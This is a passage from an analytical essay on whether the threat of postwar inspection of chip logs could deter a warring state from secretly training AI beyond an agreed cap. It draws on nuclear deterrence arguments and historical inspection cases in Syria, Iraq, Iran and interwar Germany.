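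A lead of three to seven months could matter a great deal in a campaign, but it is probably too short for domination at the present pace of development. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney used similar evidence, an estimate that China was about six months behind, to argue that superintelligence need not lead to world domination.

These figures may understate how far A could fall behind, because they describe developers who are all trying to get ahead. If A keeps to the cap, it isn't catching up, and B's lead can grow until A discovers it, which might take some time. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Chinese and Japanese models had by June 2026 come closer to American ones faster than intelligence agencies had expected, even though their developers weren't hiding them. The peacetime lags are a better guide to how long A would need to catch up after it discovered the violation and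 dropped the cap, though the war would rule out some of the usual shortcuts, such as training a model on the answers of a rival's public one.

Faster progress would also make the same lead in time more valuable. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends *Superintelligence Strategy* by arguing that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability during an intelligence recursion. At ten times the present speed of development, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of today's progress.

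A's best way to close the gap may be to steal B's weights. Security specialists grade AI developers on a five-level scale, and only developers at the top level can keep out a determined, well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A wartime government would presumably guard its weights better, but B couldn't be sure of keeping its lead. A theft would also show A that B had broken the cap. The risk of being discovered by spies during the war therefore deters B even if it expects it could turn inspectors away afterwards.

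### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect A

If A has nuclear weapons, B can't impose terms on it without dealing with A's *second strike*, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in the 80,000 Hours interview, describe three ways to remove it and doubt that AI would make any of them dependable:

- B could try to destroy all of A's nuclear weapons at once. AI could combine data from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to search for submarines, but it would have to find every one of them in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, A could hide its mobile launchers under netting and build decoys, neither of which takes advanced technology.
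- B could try to cut A's leaders off from their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country.
- B could build a missile defence. It would have to stop hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, mixed with decoys, in less than half an hour. The United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

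B couldn't rehearse an attack like this either, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on a plan nobody had ever tried. Rendall and colleagues cite a similar view from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to the defender.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear forces have survived because destroying them was too expensive, not physically impossible, and that AI could lower that cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence can't keep up. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000, the state with the better AI could build interceptors faster than its rival could afford missiles. It could also put many radar satellites in orbit to track submarines by their wakes. Pimpale expects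 AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

The example's numbers don't quite work. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the example needs a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve, judging by Pimpale's spending figures for two American launch companies. Research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of their costs, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects these savings, since much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing, but relying on them makes the forecast less certain.

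For B, time is a bigger problem than cost. Satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors would take years to build, and A could watch B building them. Winter-Levy suggests comparing how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state can adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there may be a "window of vulnerability", especially if the advantage comes from better analysis of data that a state already collects, because its rivals may not notice. A run that starts in month eight of a two-year war could open such a window only if AI progress became much faster than it has been. Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't rule that out, and they want governments to plan for it. Otherwise, a model from one secret run is very unlikely to give B a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed A before the war ends.

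### Refusing inspection takes less than dominance

That conclusion means A won't be at B's mercy, but it gives much less reason to expect that A's inspectors will get into B's data centres. To keep them out, B only has to refuse and accept the consequences, which doesn't require dominating anyone.

Nuclear weapons would help B refuse an inspection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a nuclear-armed state is very hard to coerce on matters it cares about, however weak it is otherwise. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea, yet the stronger side has limited leverage in both cases. The best argument against a decisive advantage is that nuclear deterrence will survive in the age of AI. If it does, B can't dictate terms to a nuclear-armed A, but A can't force a nuclear-armed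 B to open its logs either.

The objection therefore doesn't need its second premise. Suppose the forbidden model helps B hold its line until A agrees to a ceasefire on B's terms, which don't include inspections. B has no decisive advantage, and A's cities and missiles are untouched, but inspectors never see B's logs. In the condition for deterrence, $w$ is the chance that B can refuse inspection, which can be high even if the chance that B comes to dominate A is close to zero.

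### What B's leaders would expect

B's decision in month eight depends on what its leaders believe about the model, regardless of who is right about submarines and interceptors. There is some reason to think they would be sceptical. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and whether he would act on it.

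Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He doesn't go higher partly because the Chinese establishment may find it hard to entertain speculation about decisive advantages. This is one analyst's judgement about a state that fears a rival's AI, rather than a state deciding whether to build its own in secret. But it suggests that a government could take the idea of a decisive advantage from AI seriously enough to act on it.

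Scepticism about AI does little to make the later inspection a stronger deterrent. If B's leaders think the model would make little difference, they have little to gain by cheating, whether or not anyone will ever read the logs. The inspection has to restrain leaders who believe in the model, but they also expect to win the war with it and escape inspection. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. B's generals could sincerely overrate a model they have never used.

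### Three wars

How much the threat of inspection can do depends on the kind of war that A and B are fighting.

Suppose the war lasts ten weeks. B starts a four-month run in the second week, and the ceasefire comes before the run is finished, so B has gained nothing on the battlefield. If inspectors arrive promptly, they may find the run before anyone has used the model, so even a modest penalty leaves B worse off than if it had complied. The threat of inspection is therefore strongest when B expects a war this short, but B then has little reason to cheat anyway. Inspection is more useful to A as a safeguard after the ceasefire, when B has a half-trained model and both a motive and an opportunity to finish it. The prospect of an early visit gives B a good reason to stop. B's leaders might still have started the run because they expected a longer war, in which case the threat failed to deter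 them.

Suppose that the war lasts four years, A has no nuclear weapons, and the forbidden model breaks A's power grid and command networks in the third year. A surrenders. B then controls access to its own data centres, so A cannot enforce the promised inspection. If B's leaders were confident of this outcome when they started the run, the sealed logs did not deter them. A can follow the same reasoning, so it may also break the cap well before the surrender.

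The third war also lasts for years, but A and B both have nuclear weapons and neither can win. A crisis over Taiwan might lead to this kind of war, and Rendall and colleagues think such a crisis is more likely to cause war if the United States and China race to build AI. B uses its secret model to hold a front or wreck some ports, but can't use it to end the war on its own terms. When the two sides negotiate, A can't force an inspection, but it may be able to offer things B wants, such as frozen assets, prisoners or an end to a blockade. If B refuses to open the logs, it will have to give up some of these, and A will take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

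In this case, the threat of inspection deters B somewhat. How much depends on how badly B needs a settlement, whether A asks for the inspection or trades it away, and how the penalty for a violation compares with the consequences of refusing inspection. If refusing would hurt B less than letting A read the logs, B will keep them sealed, so the consequences of refusal limit the penalty that B has to fear. A treaty with very severe penalties for cheating but none for refusing inspection would deter B very little.

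The logs would also be most useful to A after a stalemate, because the rivalry goes on and A urgently needs to know whether B has a model that could give B an advantage in the next war. After a surrender the information comes too late to help A, and after ten weeks there may be nothing to find.

### What might still restrain a state that expects to win

B can't be sure that the model will win the war. The training run may fail, A may bomb it or steal the weights, and B's army may not know how to use the model. Technological superiority doesn't guarantee victory either, as Winter-Levy points out, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and against the Taliban. In the earlier calculation, where B had a 20% chance of winning without the model, a penalty as bad as defeat deterred B if the model raised that chance to no more than about 53%. B's doubts about the model could therefore decide whether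 the penalty deters it.

If a government thinks its secret model probably won't win the war, the threat of inspection afterward keeps much of its force, as long as defeat would actually let the inspectors in. The threat is much weaker if B has nuclear weapons and could refuse inspection even after losing. It also does little to deter a government that is already close to losing and would take any chance to avoid defeat.

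Third states might demand an inspection where A can't. A neighbour of B has good reason to worry about an untested model in the hands of a government that has just won a war, and a state that supplies B with chips or buys its exports has some leverage. Such pressure might work after an ordinary victory, but not if B has a decisive advantage, which by definition lets B impose its terms on third states too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI doesn't give its owner a decisive advantage, the winner of a race can't dominate all the other states together, and they may catch up in time.

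But third states would have to act together, and many would rather trade with the winner. Winter-Levy calls the record of using economic sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". The prospect of such pressure probably adds only a little to the threat against a nuclear-armed winner, and more to the threat against a winner that has no nuclear weapons and depends on imports. A and B could strengthen the threat by bringing third states into the agreement before any war. B would then owe the inspection to those states as well, and a peace treaty between A and B alone couldn't cancel that obligation.

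The remaining reply is that an advantage that is less than decisive leaves B exposed later. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it do so while suffering almost no harm. A winner with only a decisive advantage might still lose some of its cities to surviving warheads, and most winners would have much less than a decisive advantage. If rivals need three to seven months to catch up once they are free to try, B's technical lead could be gone within a year of the ceasefire. B would then face states that have similar models and remember its refusal to open the logs.

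This reply is the most convincing for a war that ends in stalemate or a narrow victory, because B can't rely on being strong enough to resist pressure for as long as the logs last. But it works only if A can still demand an inspection after the peace talks. B will negotiate while its advantage is greatest, and if A signs away its right to inspect then, building a better model two years later won't restore it. A may be safer leaving the question of inspection open in a ceasefire than settling it on B's terms.

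## Whether inspectors get in when the fighting stops

A right to inspect is worth little to A until its inspectors can get into B's data centres. Who can let them in, or make B do so, depends largely on how the war ends. B can refuse if it wins or has nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the war might bring down B's government, defeat it but leave it in office, or stop without settling anything. These three endings happened in Syria, Iraq and Iran respectively, while international inspectors were trying to find out what each country had built. The inspectors were looking for chemical weapons and uranium, so these cases are only analogies for AI.

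### Syria: the government falls

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It did so under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). The government declared a stockpile to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

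Assad had not declared everything. Inspectors had raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and had settled only seven by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Assad's government had a large say in when inspectors came and who came, though it never expelled them permanently. In 2021 the OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May. Syria replied in August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

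Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Between March 2025 and May 2026 they visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. The OPCW had gathered information pointing to more than 100 suspect locations, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of them of the type that hit Ghouta, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. These weapons had stayed hidden for more than 12 years after Syria joined the treaty, and for 17 months after the fall of the government that hid them.

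Syria's standing recovered quickly after that. In June it declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites. In July the OPCW's governing council restored Syria's voting rights and other privileges it had lost in 2021. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In November a search team also identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, as Ibrahim reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) for the Syrian state news agency. On 26 November the same agency announced, in Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*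 (2026), that a first chemical missile had been destroyed.

The new rulers opened these sites without a foreign power having to force its way in, because they had little reason to protect Assad's secrets and gained from exposing them. If a war brought down B's government, its successors might well open the data centres for similar reasons. The treaty would still bind them, since the OPCW holds that a state's obligations survive a change of government. The chance that B can refuse inspection, written $w$ in the condition for deterrence, would then be low.

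But a new government can hand over only what it can find. In January 2026 inspectors visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to them. Israel had bombed known stockpiles after Assad fell, to keep them away from radicals. In March 2026 the inspectors had to leave for several weeks because of the new war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that his country will ever have a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

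An AI model would be easier to lose track of than a cylinder. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive that an officer could carry across a border in a pocket. Foreign governments might also bomb B's data centres as its government collapsed, for the same reason that Israel bombed the stockpiles, and this would destroy the logs along with the chips. If the chips survive, inspectors could learn what B trained, and B's engineers could supply the missing details, but the inspectors might still not know who has a copy of the model.

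The prospect of inspection after this ending also deters less than the easy access suggests, because B's leaders would already have lost power and an inspection would add little to that loss.

### Iraq: the government loses and stays

Iraq's case is closer than Syria's to B's decision in month eight. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government started a crash programme to build a single nuclear bomb. Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in the fuel for its research reactors near Baghdad, which the IAEA inspected about twice a year. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, ordered engineers to prepare to extract the uranium from this fuel. They aimed to have a bomb by about April 1991.

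IAEA inspectors came in November 1990, counted the fuel and correctly found that none was missing. Iraq was still getting its equipment ready and hadn't yet diverted any. In January 1991 the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, wrecked the site and ended the project.

The prospect of another inspection within about six months did not stop Iraq from starting to divert fuel for a bomb. Iraq expected to have the bomb ready at about the time of that visit, so the inspectors might have discovered the missing fuel too late to do anything about it. (Its timetable was probably too optimistic, but deterrence depends on what the government expected.) This was one government's decision, and Saddam took unusual risks. Still, it is an example of a state at war with much of the world deciding to break an inspection agreement while inspectors were still visiting.

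The coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait but did not occupy Iraq. Saddam stayed in power, and the United Nations Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on his accepting inspectors with much wider powers than the IAEA normally has. They began work in May 1991. In June a team found trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. These finds exposed a large secret programme that the IAEA's routine inspections had missed for years.

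Four years of some of the most intrusive inspections ever carried out didn't expose the crash programme, the part of the story that matters most here. Inspectors had accounted for the reactor fuel after the war, so nothing about it looked wrong. The programme came to light only after Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. The Iraqi government, expecting him to talk, admitted the plan to divert the fuel and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted having filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

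In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections of new sites, and at the end of October it blocked most of the others. It backed down in November under threat of attack, but in December the chief weapons inspector reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes began, and the search for hidden weapons did not resume until November 2002.

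Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, think Iraq was never likely to be open with inspectors, because Saddam was still in power. They see a similar pattern in Germany after the First World War, which had a new, democratic government but had not been invaded and kept much of its military leadership. The military evaded the disarmament terms, and by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing them. Iraq's opponents also lost interest, as several members of the Security Council wanted to trade with it again. West Germany, by contrast, which the Allies occupied after 1945, readily accepted disarmament. Koch and colleagues judge the 1998 air strikes on Iraq counterproductive, and suggest that armed escorts with authority to use force might help inspectors more after a war.

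If B loses but keeps its government, A's inspectors will probably get in for a while. How long they keep access depends on whether the winners still care, and in both Germany and Iraq enforcement broke down after only about eight years. AI inspectors would have less to search than the inspectors in Iraq, who had to search a whole country for things they didn't know existed. By Shavit's estimates, one inspector would take a little over three weeks to check the 63 chips needed to catch a month-long training run. If the logs are intact, A could learn whether B trained AI in secret long before the winners lose interest, so it has good reason to read the logs first.

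But logs record training, and the Iraqi plan never reached a stage that a log would have recorded. If B spends the war collecting data, writing code and hiding chips for a training run it means to start later, the sealed logs will show no sign of it. Inspectors would need engineers to talk, as Kamel did, and no treaty can guarantee that any will.

### Iran: the fighting pauses

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usually needed for weapons. If Iran enriched this uranium further, it could have enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month. They could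 no longer do so after the war began, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites.

Just before the attack, Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing started, but cancelled. As of November 2026 they had still not visited, and the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

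A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought new strikes on nuclear facilities. By June the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding. Iran maintained that the bombed enrichment sites were off limits to inspectors, but Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, cited the memorandum and insisted that inspections would happen (Euronews, *IAEA chief says nuclear inspections of Iran's enrichment sites 'going to happen'*, 24 June 2026).

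Inspectors had not returned to the affected sites by 7 September, when Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had received neither access to them nor information about them. They still had not returned by 13 November, the date of the agency's last quarterly report before December 2026. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), by the Associated Press reporter Stephanie Liechtenstein. Iran also said it was firmly committed to resuming inspections once conditions allowed. The IAEA asked for gradual steps and said it could return at short notice. Between February and November, its inspectors saw only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and worries them least.

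This is a poor result for anyone who hopes to compel access by force. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran in two wars, and the United States had blockaded its ports. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but 17 months after the first strikes the agency knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* points out that Iran had already begun to restrict inspectors in 2021, so the bombing isn't the only cause.

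Iran's stated reason for refusing inspection is that the agency would pass secrets to the states that attacked it. It also complained in November about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Delaying inspection until after a war is supposed to ease this worry, but in Iran the next war began eight months after the 2025 one ended. If A and B stop shooting but expect to start again, the generals in B can argue, perhaps correctly, that opening B's data centres to inspectors would help A choose targets.

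A and B could reduce this problem through the design of the inspection. The inspectors might pick chips by serial number and have B send those chips to a neutral country, so that nobody from A learns where the data centres are. The agreement could also schedule the first inspection for a set number of days after any ceasefire, so that B can't delay it by saying that the war isn't really over. B could still refuse the inspection, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement.

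### What a break in the record does

Grossi told the board in September 2026 that the agency had lost *continuity of knowledge* of Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The term means an unbroken record of the material, which inspectors keep with seals, cameras and regular counts. The record lets them check a store by looking at the seal and the footage. If it is interrupted, they have to find and measure all the material again, and by measuring they can learn only what is there now.

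A recount after the fighting can still settle a lot about uranium. If inspectors eventually weigh 440.9 kilograms, most of the worry about that stock goes away. If they find only 400, the missing 41 kilograms are nearly a tenth of the total, or roughly one bomb's worth by Grossi's estimate, and could be under rubble or in a tunnel. A recount also can't show whether Iran enriched other uranium at a site the inspectors never knew about.

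AI is harder to inspect than uranium because a recount settles almost nothing. B may still have every chip it declared before the war, but inspectors can't tell from the number of chips what they computed. A recount can reveal that uranium was stolen, but not that a model's weights were copied, because copying leaves the original in place. AI inspectors therefore depend on the record of use, and if part of it is missing, they can't reconstruct it by counting hardware.

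How much a gap weakens inspection depends on how it arose. In the earlier example, B owns 100,000 chips, and a forbidden run that lasts a month uses about 3,800 of them. Suppose A's bombs destroy half of B's chips at random. About half of the chips used in the run are destroyed too, so their share of the surviving chips stays about the same, and a sample of 63 still has a 90% chance of catching the run. Now suppose the bombs destroy very few chips, but B can claim 5% of its chips as war losses and choose which ones. B can include all 3,800 in that claim, and inspectors could then examine every remaining chip without finding anything. If B spread the run over a year and used the same 314 chips throughout, it would need to claim only about 0.3% of its chips as losses.

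Inspectors therefore need to know whether B's losses were deliberate. A can help because it has records of what it bombed and when. If B says that a missile destroyed a rack of chips in March, but A hit nothing near that building until June, A's records contradict the claim. Inspectors could also check serial numbers in the wreckage. Both checks work better if B gave a neutral body sealed records of where its chips were during the war, updating them as it went on.

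Besides the chips' logs, B needs the training transcripts that match the logged fingerprints. These are also at risk, because they sit in ordinary storage, which can burn. If the chips survive and the transcripts don't, inspectors won't be able to tell whether the fingerprints belong to a forbidden model or a permitted one. B could guard against this by keeping encrypted copies of the transcripts in several places, and an agreement could require it to.

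Some gap is likely to remain, and someone has to decide what it means. For years, inspectors in Syria pointed to discrepancies that suggested hidden weapons, and the finds of May 2026 proved them right. Russia still disputed this in September, when its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising its work and questioned its findings against Assad's government (The National, *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials*, 2026).

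In Iraq the same kind of inference went badly wrong. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stockpile in 1991 without inspectors present, and could never fully document the destruction. It had also lied about its programmes for years, so the American and British governments had some reason for suspicion. By 2003 they took the gaps in its accounts as evidence that it still had the weapons. They invaded, and the search afterwards found no stockpiles.

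Nobody can yet say which of these cases Iran will resemble. The IAEA calls its lack of information a proliferation concern, but it doesn't claim that Iran has built a weapon.

A and B could agree in advance that B bears the burden of proof for any lost records it can't match to a known attack, and that other losses count as evidence of neither guilt nor innocence. This would probably work better than treating every gap as proof of guilt. That rule would stop B from gaining by burning its own logs, but it would also let A create the proof by bombing B's data centres, and B would have little reason to comply if it expected a guilty verdict anyway. Excusing every gap that B blames on the war would let B burn its logs without penalty. Even under the better rule, B could hide a run in a building that A really did bomb, but only if it guessed correctly which building that would be or moved the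 chips there in time.

A government that cheats and then regrets it could end up in Iraq's position. If B trains a forbidden model and secretly deletes it before the ceasefire, the logs will still show the run, and B will have no way to prove that it kept no copy. B would do better to bring in a neutral witness before deleting the model.

### How far the cases carry over

Three cases are too few to estimate $w$. They suggest that access is easiest after a government falls, temporary when a beaten government survives, and doubtful when the war may resume. But each of these findings rests mainly on one country, where events could easily have gone differently. If Assad's own generals had replaced him, for instance, they might have kept hiding the weapons.

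All three were also weaker states that faced stronger powers or international bodies, and none had nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies could not keep inspectors in Iraq after 1998 or get them back into Iran's bombed sites by November 2026, and A would find it harder still to make a nuclear-armed equal admit them. In this respect, the cases probably make access look easier than it would be in B.

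The three cases may also make getting inspectors in look harder than it would be. Iraq had no right to inspect American laboratories in return, and Iran can't send anyone to look at Israel's reactor, so both gave up secrets and learned nothing about their enemies. A and B would each hold logs that the other wants to read, and a B that had kept to the cap would have its own reason to want inspections, because it would need to know whether A had done the same. They could open their logs on the same day, or a few chips at a time, so that neither has to go first. None of the three cases tests an exchange like that. It would also do little to persuade a B that had cheated to let inspectors in, since B could gain more by hiding its own run than by learning about A's.

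## What happens to states found to have cheated

Suppose the inspectors do get in and find from the logs that B trained a model far above the cap. Whether the prospect of being found out could have stopped B in month eight depends on what B's government expected other states to do about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection probably won't deter a violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He asked "After detection—what?" in a magazine article the next year.

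Iklé considered four consequences: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured state, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. Roberts (2001) re-examined his argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". Postwar inspection would make this problem worse, because inspectors would be reporting a violation that was already years old to people who had just lived through a war. An illegal training run may seem minor to them compared with the bombing of cities.

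The injured state can break off relations or impose sanctions. Iklé thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might hold back to protect policies it cared about more. During the war, A has already cut its trade with B, so it has little left to take away. After the ceasefire, A could refuse to restore that trade, but by then it may care more about keeping the peace.

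Military measures can put the injured state back where it would have been without an agreement, which here means A would drop the cap and train a similar model itself. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, and summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". B keeps what it gained during the war and loses only what the agreement would have been worth to it afterwards. Yet some designs for AI agreements rely mainly on this threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which special hardware lets states prove how they use their chips. States that cheat would face retaliation through other channels, and the other states would probably stop complying too. This would deter a government that badly wants the cap to last, but a government that is losing a war probably has more urgent concerns.

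Iklé put more hope in measures that leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed. The injured state would conclude that its rival was dangerous, give up on negotiated limits and build up its forces until the cheat had lost more than it gained. To make this threat believable, a state has to show that it will accept higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. With AI, A would be punishing B by building the systems both sides had agreed not to build. B may doubt that A would do this, because A would also have to accept the danger that the cap was meant to prevent.

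Roberts recounts that by 2001 states had better tools for dealing with violations. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and several treaties had their own bodies for handling disputes. But the newer treaties also had many more members, and a given violation did not threaten most of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Governments that didn't want to impose penalties could also dispute the evidence, especially when it came from American intelligence. An AI agreement might do better here, because logs that a neutral laboratory had checked would be harder to dispute.

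### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. In December 1924 the Allied inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and held more equipment than the treaty allowed. Britain and France had hinted that they would withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. The violations delayed that withdrawal by a year.

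Germany responded by proposing a security treaty, which the governments concluded at Locarno in October 1925. The British, French and German foreign ministers received the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, although Germany had not corrected the violations.

In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles to parliament. The Allies had long known about all of them except Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues find that the speech had no effect. The Allies disbanded the inspectorate on schedule a month later, and the cooperation went on. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a Soviet air base, and German officers learned tank warfare at another site. In March 1935 Hitler openly renounced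 the treaty's military limits. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, including submarines, which the treaty had banned.

One threat that did work was to occupy more German territory. Britain and France made it in 1920 and again in 1921, and Germany quickly met many of their demands. But the threat required the two countries to agree and to be willing to send troops, and they rarely managed both. France wanted strict enforcement for its own security, while Britain wanted a stable Germany, feared a communist takeover there, and distrusted French ambitions.

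The Allies knew about most of Germany's violations of these limits while they still had troops in the country, but they let the matter drop because they wanted other things more. This bears on what B could expect after discovery, though the case differs from wartime cheating discovered later, because the victors had imposed the limits and Germany broke them after the war.

### Four cases of known violations

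Koch and colleagues studied four cases of violation, involving Germany, a Soviet radar, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, presents the study as an answer to Iklé's question. The threat of a response did not prevent the violation in any of the four cases, and only the radar violation was corrected peacefully.

In July 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars of this kind only at the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet government had expected the Americans to find the radar and accept it as a minor breach. The United States insisted on demolition, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989.

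Washington doesn't seem to have considered economic sanctions over the radar. Koch and colleagues think the prospect of better relations with the West, which Gorbachev wanted, probably mattered most. Diplomatic pressure therefore worked on a government that had something to gain from its accuser, though it took six years and a change of leader.

North Korea, by contrast, was offered concessions after it was caught. The United States learned in 2002 that the country was secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported its violations to the UN Security Council and General Assembly that year. Ifft noted in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005) that neither had acted two years later. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme in return for economic and political benefits, much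 as it had under an earlier deal that it broke. After it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, the Security Council tightened its sanctions, but the United States also offered new concessions.

These cases can't show how often fear of a penalty deters cheating, because the study includes only states that cheated, not those that considered cheating but decided against it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may look skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are rare. They also find that fear of a response had some effect on Germany and Iraq, which partly complied after they were caught.

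The institute's outlook may also have led it to choose cases that ended badly. The study approvingly quotes the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", which holds that states can reach worthwhile agreements only when they don't need them. It advises the United States to stay out of agreements that don't serve its national interest. A US Defense Department agency paid for the research. But the dates and events in the German case don't depend on that outlook.

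Their main explanation is that in three of the four cases the violator cared more about cheating than the other states cared about stopping it. If B used a forbidden model in a war against A, A may care a great deal afterward about getting rid of the model, because it could threaten A again. A has less to gain from punishing B for having used it.

### Why a proven violation may go unpunished

The law of submarine warfare may be the closest match to the agreement between A and B. In 1936 Germany accepted a protocol that forbade submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. The rule applied in wartime, and judges examined Germany's conduct after the war. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol.

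The judges then declined to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on those violations. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who had told them that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison on other grounds.

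The judgment concerned one man, and a court has more reason than a government to treat both sides alike. But A would face a similar difficulty if it had broken the cap too. If it accused B, B could ask for A's logs in return, and both governments might prefer to leave all the logs sealed. B therefore has less reason to fear a penalty if it expects A to cheat before the war is over, even if it doesn't know in month eight that A is cheating. A would be in a much better position to demand a penalty if it had kept to the cap.

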